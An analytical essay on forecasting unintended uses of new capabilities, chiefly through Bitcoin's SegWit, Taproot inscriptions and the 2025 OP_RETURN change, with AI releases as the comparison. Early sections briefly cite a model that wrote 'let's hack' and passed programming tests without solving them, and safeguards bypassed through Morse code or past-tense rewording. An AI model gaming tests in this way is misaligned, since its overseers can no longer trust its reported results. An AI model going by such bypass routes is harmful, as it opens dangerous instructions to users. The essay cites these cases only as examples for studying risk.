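# Forecasting unintended uses of new AI capabilities: evidence from blockchain upgrades

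## What is an unintended use, and what counts as foreseeing it?

An unintended use is something people do with a released capability that its developers did not state as a purpose. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency network, changed its payment rules in November 2021 through an upgrade named Taproot. Wuille, Nick and Towns (2020), in *Taproot*, proposed it to increase privacy, efficiency and flexibility in the scripts that control who may spend a coin. Users later used it to store pictures. In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language models, including GPT-3, and watched particularly for propaganda. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that people instead used the model for, among other things, spam promoting dubious medical products.

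Developers want to foresee unintended uses before release, while the design is still easy to change. Blockchains are good for studying how often developers succeed, because the designers' reasons, the objections to them and the later use are all public. AI companies keep much of the equivalent record private.

### Uses, bugs and disobedient models

An unintended use may be harmful, harmless or welcome. The definition depends on what developers stated, so applying it requires the written proposal for a blockchain upgrade, or the announcement and usage rules for a language model. Some stated purposes are too broad to show whether a use was intended. "Flexibility" was one of Taproot's aims, for example, and someone could argue that storing a picture is a flexible use. It makes more sense to go by the applications that Wuille and colleagues discuss, which are ways of spending coins. Unintended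 uses of general-purpose AI are harder to identify because its developers offer it for almost any task. The clearest cases are uses that a developer's own rules forbid. It is harder to establish that a welcome use was unintended.

A software bug is a departure from what the developers specified. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) describes one from 2013, when a flaw in a new release of the main Bitcoin program split the ledger into two competing versions and the developers went back to the old release. The split happened without anyone finding a new purpose for the software. Storing pictures through Taproot is an unintended use rather than a bug, because every computer on the network is still following the specification.

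A model can also act against its user's wishes. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities that more than 100 participants discussed at an AI safety conference, describes a system that wrote "let's hack" and then found ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. This differs from an unintended use, in which the user gets what they want and the developer is surprised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review with over 100 expert contributors, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Most harmful unintended uses belong under malicious use, while bugs and models that act against their users' wishes belong under malfunctions.

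Malfunctions and unintended uses are hard to separate when a user exploits a fault. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a released model that provided bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. The safeguard malfunctioned, which allowed a forbidden use. For forecasting, the important question is whether anyone expected people to want such instructions and to be able to get them.

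### How a blockchain upgrade happens

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep jointly, usually without a central authority. A transaction records an event, typically a transfer of cryptocurrency, and carries the digital signature of the user who submitted it. Some nodes gather waiting transactions into blocks and publish them. Every block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old block breaks its link with the next. The publishing nodes collect fees for the transactions they include. Because blocks have limited room, these fees act as a price for space, so the network's rules for counting bytes affect which uses are cheap.

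Since 2017, Bitcoin has charged a quarter of the normal rate per byte for witness data, the part of a transaction that proves the right to spend the coins. A file stored there, such as an image or a token record, is called an inscription.

Bitcoin's scripts use fewer than 200 instructions, according to *Programming on Bitcoin* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), and the designers kept them simple partly for security. Ethereum runs smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that can hold and move funds. Every node that runs a contract must get the same result. The user who calls a contract pays for the computation, and execution stops at a set limit, so nobody can jam the network with an endless loop. Anyone can publish a contract without permission, so outsiders decide what runs on the platform that Ethereum's developers release.

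An upgrade is a change to the rules or software that a network's computers run. After a soft fork, such as Taproot, computers running the old software still accept the new blocks. They reject the new blocks after a hard fork, and the network can split in two unless everyone switches together.

On Ethereum an upgrade begins as a written proposal, which anyone may submit. The author presents it on the developers' calls, revises it in response to objections, and has to win over the separate teams that write the network's software. There are at least eleven of these, by the count in the Ethereum Foundation's *Why Forkcast?*, which also sets out the usual timetable:

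- about 30 days on development networks that carry all the changes together
- about 30 days of security review
- at least 14 days on a test network with vetted operators, then at least 14 on public test networks
- about 30 days' notice before the main network switches

A test network is a copy of a blockchain network used to rehearse upgrades, and its coins have no value. The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 6* (2025) gave dates of 1, 14 and 28 October 2025 for the Fusaka upgrade on three public test networks, with the main network upgrade at least 30 days after the last of these. Under the Foundation's *Fusaka Testnet Announcement* (2025), developers would choose the main network's date only after all three test networks had upgraded.

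These rehearsals are good at exposing software faults. In February 2025 a configuration mismatch split Holešky, one of the test networks, and the Foundation applied the lessons to its later tests. Rehearsals are much less likely to expose new uses, because the coins on a test network are worthless and nobody has a reason to look for a profitable use.

Bitcoin has no comparable timetable. *Updated BIP Process* (Murch, 2025), which sets out the current rules for Bitcoin proposals, asks authors to explain their design and record important objections. It also notes that no formal or informal body decides what Bitcoin adopts. Taproot's designers posted their proposal to the developers' mailing list in May 2019. *BIP 341 (Taproot)* gave miners, who publish Bitcoin's blocks, from 24 April to 11 August 2021 to signal their readiness. The upgrade took effect on 14 November 2021, according to Blockchain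 Commons' *Breaking Down Taproot*, so critics had two and a half years to describe what people might do with it.

Undoing an upgrade means persuading the same scattered people again, and whatever users have written to the ledger in the meantime usually stays there. Ethereum's best-known reversal concerned a single smart contract, an investment fund called the DAO. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in it to take more than 3.6 million ether, the network's currency. A hard fork moved the money to a new contract from which those who had lost it could recover it. Over 85% of the votes favoured this, but turnout was very low. A minority refused, largely because they saw no defect in Ethereum itself, and continued under the old rules as a separate network, Ethereum Classic. The community now has a policy of not intervening over contract bugs or lost funds, according to *Introduction to Ethereum governance*,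 a guide on the network's website.

### How an AI release happens

The company that trains an AI model can usually decide on its own to release it. It first tests the model's capabilities, such as writing working code. An evaluation is a test that measures a capability or a tendency, for example how much the model helps with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people or programs try to find harmful uses or failures before release, and they can adapt to what they see, unlike a fixed test. Companies commonly publish the results in a system card, along with basic facts about the model's training and limitations.

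A red-team test that finds no faults is weak evidence of safety. Red teams often miss faults, especially when they have little access or few resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense got it past a model's safeguards. What testers look for depends on what somebody has already thought of. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, which in effect makes them public forecasts of which harms will matter.

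What a developer can do after releasing a model depends on the form of release. Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers, and people use it through an app or an API (an interface for other software). The developer can monitor use, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. With open weights, anyone can download the trained parameters, and the developer cannot take back downloaded copies.

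Staged deployment means releasing a system to successively larger or less restricted groups, with a decision between stages. OpenAI started GPT-3 as a private beta, and its controls included reviews of proposed applications and limits on volume. The company ended the waiting list after it became confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

### The three parts of a forecast

A forecast about use covers the kind of use, its scale and its timing, and it can be right about any one of these and wrong about the others.

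It is hard to judge whether a forecast named the right kind of use, because a vague enough description nearly always comes true. Liao and colleagues recount that people were writing non-payment data into Bitcoin well before Taproot, through an instruction called OP_RETURN. Someone who warned in 2020 that people would store data on Bitcoin would therefore have predicted nothing new, but a warning that they would put whole image files into witness data would have been a real forecast, because it could have turned out false.

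Scale is a quantity, such as a share of transactions, a sum of money or a number of users. In its 2022 review, OpenAI separated misuse that it "didn't anticipate" from misuse that it anticipated but "didn't expect to be so prevalent". In the second group, OpenAI had foreseen the kind of misuse but misjudged its scale. Such errors matter in practice because expected scale determines where the defensive work goes. OpenAI had at first directed its guidelines and detection systems at risks such as misleading political content and malware.

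Timing can be measured as lag, the time from release to the first clear record of the unintended use. A prediction with no date can't be proven wrong, because the use could still appear later. Someone may also predict the right use but expect it within weeks when it takes years, and by then no one is watching for it.

### Five outcomes

Comparing a forecast with what followed gives five possible labels.

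| Label | What happened | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | No known record has anyone describing the use before release | A search of the proposal, reviews and discussion that finds nothing |
| Underrated | Someone described the use before release but put its scale or importance far too low | A dated description with some indication of expected size, and a measure of later use |
| Accepted | Someone described the use before release, and the release went ahead without a fix | A dated description, and a released version that left the use open |
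| Caught | Someone described the problem before release, and the developers changed or delayed the release | A dated description, and a change or delay that answers it |
| False alarm | Someone predicted a use that did not appear at the predicted scale in the period observed | A dated prediction, and a measure of use over a stated period |

A use counts as "missed" when there is no record of anyone foreseeing it, so one old message can overturn the label. The label is less reliable for AI companies than for blockchains, because outsiders rarely see a company's internal risk assessments. "Underrated" and "accepted" overlap, because developers who expect a small problem will usually release without a fix. "Underrated" fits better when the record contains a low estimate, and "accepted" when people understood roughly what could happen and the release went ahead anyway.

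In a "caught" case, we may never learn whether the prediction was correct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Those safeguards may have prevented an attack, or there may have been no attack to prevent. Labelling a prediction a "false alarm" requires checking whether a safeguard blocked the predicted use, because if one did, the absence of that use does not count against the forecaster. The label is also provisional, since a use that fails to appear in three years may appear in the fourth.

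### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Public archives make this mistake easy. Someone who knows that pictures ended up on Bitcoin can search years of messages for the word "image" and may well find a remark that now looks like a prediction. The developers saw that remark, if at all, among thousands of others. Murch advises authors to search the archive before proposing anything because ideas in Bitcoin "are often rediscovered", so a message can be in the archive without the current designers knowing about it.

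Suppose reviewers raise forty worries about an upgrade, and two of them come true. A historian who starts from the two outcomes finds a warning for each and concludes that the developers ignored the signs. But before the release, the developers faced all forty worries, and acting on every one might have meant releasing nothing. A fair assessment has to include the thirty-eight worries that didn't come true. It also has to weigh each warning by how strongly it was expressed at the time, because a developer has much more reason to act on a formal objection than on a passing remark.

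### What developers say about their own foresight

In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that despite extensive research and testing, it could not predict all the beneficial ways people would use its technology, or all the ways they would abuse it. It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. OpenAI concluded that developers should release systems gradually to a widening group and learn from real use. It repeated the passage in a comment on open model weights to the NTIA, a US government agency. Learning from use helps less with open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them after release.

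OpenAI was once more inclined to wait, and initially withheld its 2019 model GPT-2 over concerns about malicious applications. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* presents the later policy of "iterative deployment" as a change of view about how AI progresses. Because OpenAI earns money from releases, it has an interest in believing that releasing models is the best way to learn about them, though that does not make the belief wrong.

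Taproot's designers made a similar admission when they declined to combine every available idea in one upgrade, partly because so large a proposal would be hard to review and would "likely miss new discoveries" that people might otherwise make along the way. They also reserved unused parts of the format for future extensions whose purposes they could not yet specify.

These statements are consistent with a developer foreseeing nine in ten uses, or only one in ten. Most of the effort belongs in testing before release if developers can foresee nine in ten, but far more of it belongs in monitoring use after release and staying able to respond if they can foresee only one in ten.

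## Why did Bitcoin's Taproot upgrade lead to stored images and tokens?

Taproot changed how Bitcoin users set and reveal the conditions for spending a coin, and nothing in the proposal concerned images. Two decisions about witness data made it cheap and convenient to store large files. The first, part of a 2017 upgrade, set the price of witness data. The second removed a limit on script size in 2019, when Taproot was still a draft.

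### What Taproot was for

A Bitcoin transaction creates outputs, which are amounts of bitcoin with a condition for spending them. The condition may be a single signature, or a script that requires, for example, signatures from four of seven people after a waiting period. Before Taproot, anyone who spent an output with such a script had to publish the whole script. Wuille (2019) explained why this was bad for privacy in *bip-taproot*, a talk to developers that December. If one company's wallet is known for using a four-of-seven script with a waiting period, anyone watching the network can guess who uses that wallet.

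Every Taproot output appears as a single public key. When everyone involved agrees to spend it, they jointly produce one signature, and no script appears on the ledger. The designers hoped nearly all spending would work this way. As a fallback, an output can commit to any number of alternative scripts through a Merkle tree, which condenses many items into one short fingerprint. The spender then publishes only the script they use, along with enough other fingerprints to prove it was in the tree. People making inscriptions use this fallback to publish scripts, which Taproot's designers had wanted to keep off the ledger.

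### How a file gets into witness data

Bitcoin limits each block to four million weight units. SegWit (short for Segregated Witness), the 2017 upgrade, counts each byte of witness data, which includes signatures, as one unit and every other byte as four. Users pay by weight, so witness data is cheaper. Bitcoin Core (2016), the project behind the main Bitcoin program, justified this discount by its effect on payments. Every node keeps a list of all unspent outputs, and a long list is a burden. Spending an output cost about 4.5 times as much as creating one, which discouraged people from clearing old outputs off the list. Signatures make up much of the cost of spending, so the discount brought the ratio down to about two.

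SegWit still limited each script to 10,000 bytes. By default, nodes also refused to relay transactions with scripts above 3,600 bytes, although miners could still include them in blocks. *Validation of Taproot Scripts* (Wuille, Nick and Towns, 2020), a companion proposal known as BIP 342, removed the 10,000-byte limit for Taproot scripts. Bitcoin Core did not apply the 3,600-byte limit to them either, so only the limits on whole transactions and blocks remained.

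The file goes into a part of the script that never runs. If a script supplies the value "false" just before an "if" instruction, every node skips the instructions inside. Nodes still download the skipped part and check that it belongs to the script. The rest of the script can be an ordinary signature check. BIP 342 kept a limit of 520 bytes on any single item of data, so the user cuts the file into pieces of up to that size. A 100 kB image needs 193 pieces, and each piece adds three extra bytes.

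Publishing the file takes two transactions:

1. The user writes the script, with the file in the skipped part, and computes the Taproot output that commits to it. A first transaction pays a small sum to this output. Nobody can see the file yet, because the ledger holds only a public key derived from its fingerprint.
2. A second transaction spends that output through the script. To do so the user has to publish the script in the witness data, and the file along with it.

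The discount applies only to data that someone reveals when spending, so the user must first create something to spend. Towns (2023), who co-wrote BIP 342, explained on the developers' mailing list that this extra transaction makes witness data a poor choice for very short messages, but that above about 140 bytes it is cheaper than OP_RETURN, the older instruction for attaching data to a payment.

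### What a 100 kB image costs

Fees depend on virtual bytes, each of which is four weight units:

fee = fee rate × (ordinary bytes + witness bytes ÷ 4)

At a fee rate of 10 satoshis per virtual byte (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin), storing a 100,000-byte image as witness data costs 250,000 satoshis, because the image counts as only 25,000 virtual bytes. If every byte counted as a full virtual byte, it would cost 1,000,000 satoshis. These figures exclude the overhead of the two transactions, which adds one or two per cent to the witness-data cost.

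The full rate is close to what people paid before SegWit. Sward, Vecna and Stonedahl (2018), in *Data Insertion in Bitcoin's Blockchain*, tested the known ways of storing files. The cheapest method stored 96,060 bytes in one transaction for about 2.04 million satoshis, at 20 satoshis per byte. At half that rate, the same file would have cost about 1.02 million satoshis.

Under the old script limit, the user could still have stored the image in witness data, but would have had to split it over several scripts, each with its own output in the first transaction and its own input in the second. Each pair of output and input takes up about 84 virtual bytes, not counting signatures.

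| How the user stores 100,000 bytes | Scripts needed | Approximate fee in satoshis |
|---|---|---|
| Witness data under Taproot | 1 | 250,000 |
| Witness data, 10,000-byte limit | at least 10 | 258,000 |
| Witness data, 3,600-byte default setting | at least 28 | 273,000 |
| Full rate, no discount | not applicable | 1,000,000 |

By this estimate, removing the limit made a large image at most about a tenth cheaper to store, while the discount had already cut the price by three quarters. Taproot contributed more by making inscriptions convenient, since software for making or displaying one could treat the file as one continuous object instead of reassembling it from 28 scripts.

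### Why the designers removed the limit

The first draft of the Taproot script rules kept the 10,000-byte limit. In *bip-tapscript resource limits*, a post to the mailing list on 18 September 2019, Wuille (2019) wrote that he and Andrew Poelstra, a cryptographer at the Bitcoin company Blockstream, had wondered whether the old limits were still necessary. He believed the only ones that mattered were "those that reduce total memory usage, or verification CPU usage per witness byte".

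The limit on script size was once important because older versions of Bitcoin processed the entire script for every signature check. A script of 10,000 signature checks would make each node process 10,000 bytes 10,000 times, and an attacker could use such scripts to slow the network down. Taproot computes a fingerprint of the script once and reuses it, so the work per signature no longer grows with the length of the script. Wuille therefore proposed dropping the limit.

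He tested verification time carefully, using the slowest blocks he could construct. A block full of stack-shuffling instructions took 4.3 seconds to verify, against 3.8 seconds for one full of signature checks. Partly because of such tests, he recommended keeping the 520-byte limit on single items and the limit of 1,000 items in working memory. He wanted to remove the other limits partly because interacting limits make it hard to write software that builds complicated spending conditions, since a script can satisfy one limit and break another.

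The archive lists no replies to this email. A week later Bitcoin Optech (2019), a technical newsletter, described the proposal in terms of processor time and memory, and said that removing unneeded rules would simplify advanced scripts. On 9 October, Wuille (2019) announced in *Taproot updates* that the draft no longer limited script size or the number of instructions. Since validation time no longer depended on either, he wrote, "these limits serve no purpose, but complicate creation of Scripts". Wuille and colleagues gave the same reason in the final rationale in BIP 342, writing that processor time per signature check "is no longer proportional to the size of the script being executed".

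None of these texts discusses whether the 10,000-byte limit on scripts had been preventing anything besides slow validation. Wuille did consider misuse of another part of Taproot in his December talk. He said the Merkle tree of alternative scripts still needed a maximum depth, because otherwise spammers could use it to store "kilobytes of text". Later in the same talk, he said the limit on scripts had no use. At the maximum depth of 128 levels, with 32 bytes per level, someone could hide about 4 kB in the tree. With the script limit removed, a script could hold nearly 400 kB under the default limit on transaction size, and close to 4 MB if a miner cooperated.

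The talk indicates that the designers had thought about people filling Bitcoin with text and had guarded one place against it. They judged the script limit by a different danger, and once that danger was gone, they had no reason to reconsider the limit.

### Had anyone warned about stored data?

By 2019, people had been storing files on Bitcoin for years. Sward and colleagues show a 14,400-byte photograph of Nelson Mandela stored in December 2013 and a 34,600-byte cartoon image from April 2017. A useful warning would have had to connect this practice with cheap witness data or with the removal of the script limit.

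In its 2016 review of SegWit, Bitcoin Core came close to predicting the size of the problem. It estimated that blocks would hold about 2 MB of data once everyone used SegWit, and 4 MB in the worst case. The project was concerned that larger blocks would travel more slowly between miners and take more resources to process, which might lead people to stop running nodes. These effects don't depend on what the data contains, and the project did not discuss who might want to buy so much block space.

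In May 2017 the researcher Sergio Demian Lerner examined that gap between the expected case and the worst case in *Some real-world results about the current Segwit Discount* (Lerner, 2017). He analysed 1,000 recent blocks, estimated that ordinary payments would produce blocks of about 1.7 MB, and argued that a 4 MB ceiling "leaves a lot of extra witness space for spam". He warned that a group of miners with fast connections could pad their blocks with junk at almost no cost to themselves, putting slower competitors at a disadvantage. Another participant, James Hilliard, replied that the discount was meant to restrain the growth of the list of unspent outputs, which witness spam never enters.

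Lerner correctly identified the spare space but was wrong about who would use it. His proposed remedy, charging witness data half the normal rate instead of a quarter, would still have doubled the cost of storing the 100 kB image, to 500,000 satoshis.

The nearest thing to a warning is in the conclusion of the 2018 survey, where Sward and colleagues called SegWit's effect on long-term storage in input scripts "an important question for future testing and research". They identified the practice and the upgrade that turned out to matter, but they made no prediction. They asked whether such storage would remain feasible, which could just as easily mean that SegWit would make it harder. They also thought that even the cheapest methods might be too expensive for large files at recent bitcoin prices.

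At the December 2019 talk, an audience member also asked how Taproot's plans for future instructions would affect coloured coins, a type of token in which particular bitcoins represent some other asset. The discussion that followed was about how one script might pass control to another, and did not cover storage.

Bitcoin Optech also ran a seven-week public review of Taproot in late 2019, in which dozens of outsiders could have asked what the limit prevented. Wuille reported many questions and good suggestions in the first weeks, then a steep drop in participation. The review led to only a few changes to the rules, and most comments asked for clearer explanations.

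Two later claims point the other way. Blockchain.News' *Bitcoin (BTC) SegWit Witness Discount Enables 4MB Non-Monetary Data Per Block* (2025) reports a statement by BitMEX Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, that people recognised in 2017 that the discount could be used to store 4 MB of non-monetary data per block. The article cites no document from 2017. The other claim is a reply to *Enforce witness script size limit for tapscript* (luke-jr, 2024), in which the developer Luke Dashjr proposed applying the 3,600-byte setting to Taproot scripts and called its absence an oversight. A participant called vostrnad replied that developers, including Dashjr, had discussed the relaxed setting while designing Taproot. Dashjr insisted that "There was no discussion of removing spam filters". Both may be right, since vostrnad said the setting was relaxed to allow scripts with more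 than 20 signers, and developers could have discussed that without mentioning images.

On this evidence, the label for Taproot is "missed", because none of the design emails, BIP 342, the newsletter, the talk, the 2017 exchange or the 2018 survey describes people putting whole files into Taproot scripts. The search did not cover private conversations, most of the chat logs from the review sessions, or most of the forum and social media posts about SegWit from 2016 and 2017. If the post that BitMEX Research had in mind turns up, the label for the SegWit discount would change to "underrated" or "accepted", depending on what the post's author expected. Taproot's label might stay the same, because a post about the discount would not cover the script limit.

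### How large the use became

By late January 2023, a little over fourteen months after Taproot took effect, a project called Ordinals was attracting buyers and furious opponents. It gives every satoshi a serial number and ties an inscription to one of them, so that people can trade the file as an NFT (a non-fungible token, or unique digital collectible). Later in 2023, others used the same method for BRC-20 tokens. A BRC-20 inscription holds a few words of text that create, issue or transfer units of a token. Bitcoin's nodes don't interpret this text, so separate software reads all the records in sequence and works out who owns what. Trading these tokens can therefore generate many small inscriptions, while storing a picture takes only one.

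In May 2023, Moth (2023), in *Witness script validation to reject arbitrary data*, complained to the mailing list that inscriptions and BRC-20 tokens were overloading the network, and asked whether allowing data in the skipped branch had been an oversight. Inscriptions compete with payments for block space, and according to Atlas21's *Jimmy Song criticizes the Taproot upgrade for not anticipating inscriptions* (2025), miners collected a record $9.99 million in inscription fees on 16 December 2023.

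Demand did not stay at that level. Daily fees from inscriptions ranged from $3,060 to $537,400 in 2025, so the best day that year brought in about a twentieth of the record. Leonidas, a leading promoter of Ordinals, estimates that Ordinals and Runes, a later token scheme, have contributed more than $500 million in total. He has an interest in a high figure, and the total does not separate inscriptions from Runes. Even a developer who had foreseen this use in 2019 would have had great trouble predicting its size, because it varied more than a hundredfold from one period to another.

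Large scripts have so far served mainly for storage. A pseudonymous analyst, SteveSimple, reports that 99.98% of the scripts above the old limit store data, nearly always in a branch that never runs. The precision of that figure deserves some scepticism because it comes from a social media post by a critic of the change. Large scripts also have intended uses. Participants in Dashjr's 2024 discussion pointed to BitVM, a project that needs very large scripts to run complex contracts on Bitcoin. They also objected that restoring the limit could make it hard for people to recover coins already locked under such scripts.

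### Was it SegWit or Taproot?

When Ordinals appeared, many Bitcoin users blamed Taproot, partly because of a widely shared blog post which said the upgrade had made data storage far cheaper. The developer Peter Todd disputed this in The Block's *While Bitcoin maxis scorn 'dirty trick' NFT project Ordinals* (2023). He said SegWit had cut the cost by around 75% and Taproot by at most a further 10%, though Taproot had also made it easier to keep a file in a single transaction. The post's author later corrected it. Todd's figure agrees with the estimate above of the cost of splitting an image over 28 scripts. The blogger Seth For Privacy made the same case in December 2023, and worried that people would cite inscriptions to argue against any further change to Bitcoin.

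Jimmy Song, a Bitcoin developer and author, blamed Taproot itself in September 2025. He argued that its designers had ignored the "social attack surface". Bitcoin's supporters had high hopes for Taproot, so using it for cartoon pictures was a good way to annoy them, which gave the upgrade what he called trolling value. He also thinks Taproot has delivered little of the promised privacy, partly because joint signatures proved awkward to use.

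Todd's figures mostly address a different question from Song's account, since they concern the price of storage and Song is describing a motive. A discount can go unused for years until someone has a reason to use it. The dates give Song some support, because cheap witness data had been available for more than five years before Ordinals without a comparable boom. But besides Taproot, a large NFT market had grown up on other networks in 2021, and somebody had written software that made inscriptions easy to produce. The timing can't separate the effects of these changes from the appeal of provoking Taproot's admirers or the convenience of a single large script.

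The most plausible explanation is that SegWit made storage cheap, Taproot made it simpler, and the NFT market created demand for it. If so, a reviewer who looked only at Taproot in 2019 would have seen a change worth a few per cent and might reasonably have let it pass. To foresee the stored images and tokens, the reviewer would have had to consider Taproot together with SegWit's discount from two years earlier and an NFT market that hardly existed yet.

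In the 2024 discussion, Wuille held that the designers had overlooked nothing. He called removing the limit a deliberate choice and wrote that "on-chain data storage is inherent to having a flexible scripting system". He added that Bitcoin's limit on block weight already caps the burden on nodes, and that since blocks are full anyway, unwanted data burdens a node no more than payments do. This is a good argument that removing the limit was defensible, but it does not show that anyone considered file storage in 2019, and the emails from that year suggest that nobody did.

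Dashjr and Wuille disagree about what the old settings were for. Dashjr regards the limits on what nodes pass on as spam filters, which made it safe for the underlying rules to be permissive. Wuille thinks the script settings existed to discourage constructions that might overload the software. Since people who had worked on the same program for years disagreed about a limit's purpose after its removal, it would have been worthwhile to ask about it beforehand.

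### Would a ban have worked?

In *Ordinal Inscription Size Limits*, posted to the mailing list on 27 January 2023, Dickinson (2023) asked whether developers should restrict the size of inscriptions. Poelstra, who had discussed the old limits with Wuille in 2019, replied within the hour that he saw no sensible way to do so.

Poelstra argued that if developers banned useless data, people would disguise it as something useful, such as signatures or public keys that belong to nobody. Disguising it would roughly double their cost. If they were willing to pay double, the ban would fail, and if they weren't, competition for block space would soon drive them away without one. Developers could also restrict the useful items, for instance by allowing at most 20 signatures per witness, but that would bring back the interacting limits that Taproot had deliberately removed. Poelstra granted that there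 was a reasonable case against the data, since speculation in NFTs could push up fees for everyone and crowd out payments, but he didn't see "any principled way to stop this".

Greg Tonoski, a critic of inscriptions, replied eleven months later that he had found no evidence that a restriction would lead to worse behaviour, and that none had occurred before witness data existed. He argued that the real problem was the discount, because without it nobody would have chosen witness data for storage. He also objected that Poelstra had treated a complete ban as the only option, when Dickinson had asked about a size limit. A measure that only reduced the volume of data could still be worth having.

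Tonoski is wrong about the history. Sward and colleagues found that by June 2017 people had written about 2.6 MB of text into Bitcoin as fake addresses, which left about 129,000 outputs that nobody can ever spend. Nodes can't tell a fake address from a real one, so they must keep these outputs on their lists indefinitely. That is worse for the network than an inscription, which nodes can delete once they have checked it. But the same figures support Tonoski's broader point. All the text hidden this way over eight years would fit in one block filled with witness data, so a high price does seem to have kept the practice small.

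The discount also weakens the effect of Poelstra's ban in a way that Tonoski did not address, because fake keys can go in discounted witness data instead of in outputs, which are charged at the full rate. Boris Nagaev pointed out in the same discussion that a user can write a script that accepts any one of many keys, make all but one of them fake, and reveal the whole list as witness data. If fake keys double the cost, as Poelstra estimated, the 100 kB image would cost about 500,000 satoshis, half the price of storing 100 kB at the full rate.

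Poelstra's claim that doubling the cost of storage would make no difference is less convincing. Competition raises fees for payments and images alike, but a ban that doubled the cost of storage alone would make images more expensive relative to payments. Some buyers would presumably drop out, though how many is unknown. Many of the people who paid $9.99 million for inscriptions in one day would probably have paid double, but buyers on a quiet day in 2025 may have been more sensitive to price.

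Todd, replying to Moth in May 2023, also thought that blocking every method of storing data was hopeless. The maintainers closed Dashjr's 2024 proposal after most reviewers rejected it. The dispute continued into 2026 over *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (dathonohm, 2025), a plan to restrict stored data for a limited time. Kostas Karasavvas, another participant in the 2023 discussion, thought that inscriptions did little harm, since their makers paid fees like everyone else and he had always planned his disk space for full blocks. He added that this was easier to accept now that the feature already existed, and that he would have been "more conservative if we were talking about introducing it".

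## Did later forecasts about data on Bitcoin do better, and could the use be undone?

In 2025 Bitcoin's developers again had to decide whether to relax a limit on data, and this time everyone involved knew that people wanted to store files. Critics predicted a flood of data, while the developers predicted little change. Both sides published their reasons before the release.

### Why Bitcoin Core raised the OP_RETURN limit

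An OP_RETURN output carries data and can never be spent. Nodes can detect this immediately, so they leave the output off the list of unspent outputs each must keep. Bitcoin Core accepted such outputs as a less harmful alternative to fake addresses, but by default its nodes passed on only those of up to 83 bytes, which left room for 80 bytes of data. In *Retiring the 80-Byte OP_RETURN Limit* (2025), the developer Greg Sanders, posting as instagibbs, described this as enough for a hash (a short fingerprint of a document) but "too small for a photograph".

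The limit was a default setting, not a rule about which blocks are valid, so anyone could get a larger output into a block by sending the transaction directly to a willing miner. At least one mining company ran a website for this. Poinsot (2025), in *Addressing community concerns and objections regarding my recent proposal*, put the cost of storing a 10,000-byte file that way at about $60.

Antoine Poinsot, a Bitcoin developer, had proposed lifting the limit in April 2025 to help projects that build faster payment systems on top of Bitcoin. Some of these projects need to attach a small amount of data to an output, in transactions that must confirm quickly. They did not want to depend on one miner's website, so they used the public network and got around the limit by putting their data in outputs with fake public keys, which stay on every node's list permanently. An OP_RETURN output would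 cost the projects slightly less and add nothing to the list. Poinsot wanted to act soon because a project that has already launched has little reason to rewrite its software.

Bitcoin Core 30 came out on 10 October 2025. According to its release notes, it raised the default limit to 100,000 bytes, which in effect removed the limit because a transaction reaches its own maximum size first. Operators could restore the 83-byte limit with one setting. The developers had considered a smaller increase, but instagibbs wrote that any figure would be arbitrary and "likely to age poorly".

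### What critics and developers predicted

When the developers approved the change in June 2025, Jimmy Song, who later criticised Taproot's designers over inscriptions, made a testable prediction. The Block's *Bitcoin Core devs merge controversial OP_RETURN policy change into planned October release* (2025) quotes him saying outputs above 83 bytes "will increase significantly". He also expected "more garbage onchain" and continued growth in the list of unspent outputs. In the comments on instagibbs's code change, *policy: uncap datacarrier by default* (2025), the operator of a small node called the change "catastrophic" and expected images to push up fees until operators like him had to shut down.

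Few people had used large OP_RETURN outputs by then, and Poinsot thought there might be little demand for them. Chris Guida, posting as cguida6, replied that filters only make it look as if there is no demand, as a fence makes it look as if nobody wants to trespass. He believed that demand for cheap permanent storage was unlimited and would crowd out payments unless the network imposed extra costs on it.

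The developers based their forecast on price. OP_RETURN data costs four times as much per byte as witness data, so Poinsot called it "completely unplausible" that people storing large files would switch to OP_RETURN. He expected only a marginal effect, mostly on applications that needed small amounts of data in an output.

These forecasts were much better than any made about Taproot in 2019. They named a use and explained why it would or would not grow, and anyone could test them by counting transactions. The forecasters also had an easier task, because inscriptions had existed for more than two years and everyone could see what people stored and what they paid.

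### How much data arrived

Towns (2026), in *Recent OP_RETURN output statistics*, examined blocks 915,800 to 936,000, mined between 22 September 2025 and 11 February 2026. They contained 24,362,310 transactions with OP_RETURN outputs, of which 396 carried more than 83 bytes. These 396 made up 0.0016% of the transactions and 0.44% of the OP_RETURN bytes. They totalled about 2.1 MB, enough to fill two of the 20,201 blocks. Ten transactions of nearly identical size, about 82,600 bytes each, account for two fifths of that total, so a single user may have produced much of it.

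Song could still claim to have been right, because large outputs became nearly twice as common. Towns (2025), in *Limit ScriptPubkey Size >= 520 Bytes Consensus*, reported 131 large outputs out of 15,003,149 for roughly the three and a half months before this period, or about 9 per million. The later figure is about 16 per million. But large outputs had been extremely rare, and Song did not say how large an increase he would call significant.

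Cuny (2026), in *Block Space Health*, found 29 transactions with more than 1 kB of OP_RETURN data in the 30 days to late May 2026. That is slightly higher than the rate in Towns's earlier list, which had about 98 transactions above 1,000 bytes, or 21 per 30 days. Cuny also described the number of unspent outputs as flat, at 165.4 million, contrary to Song's prediction that it would keep growing.

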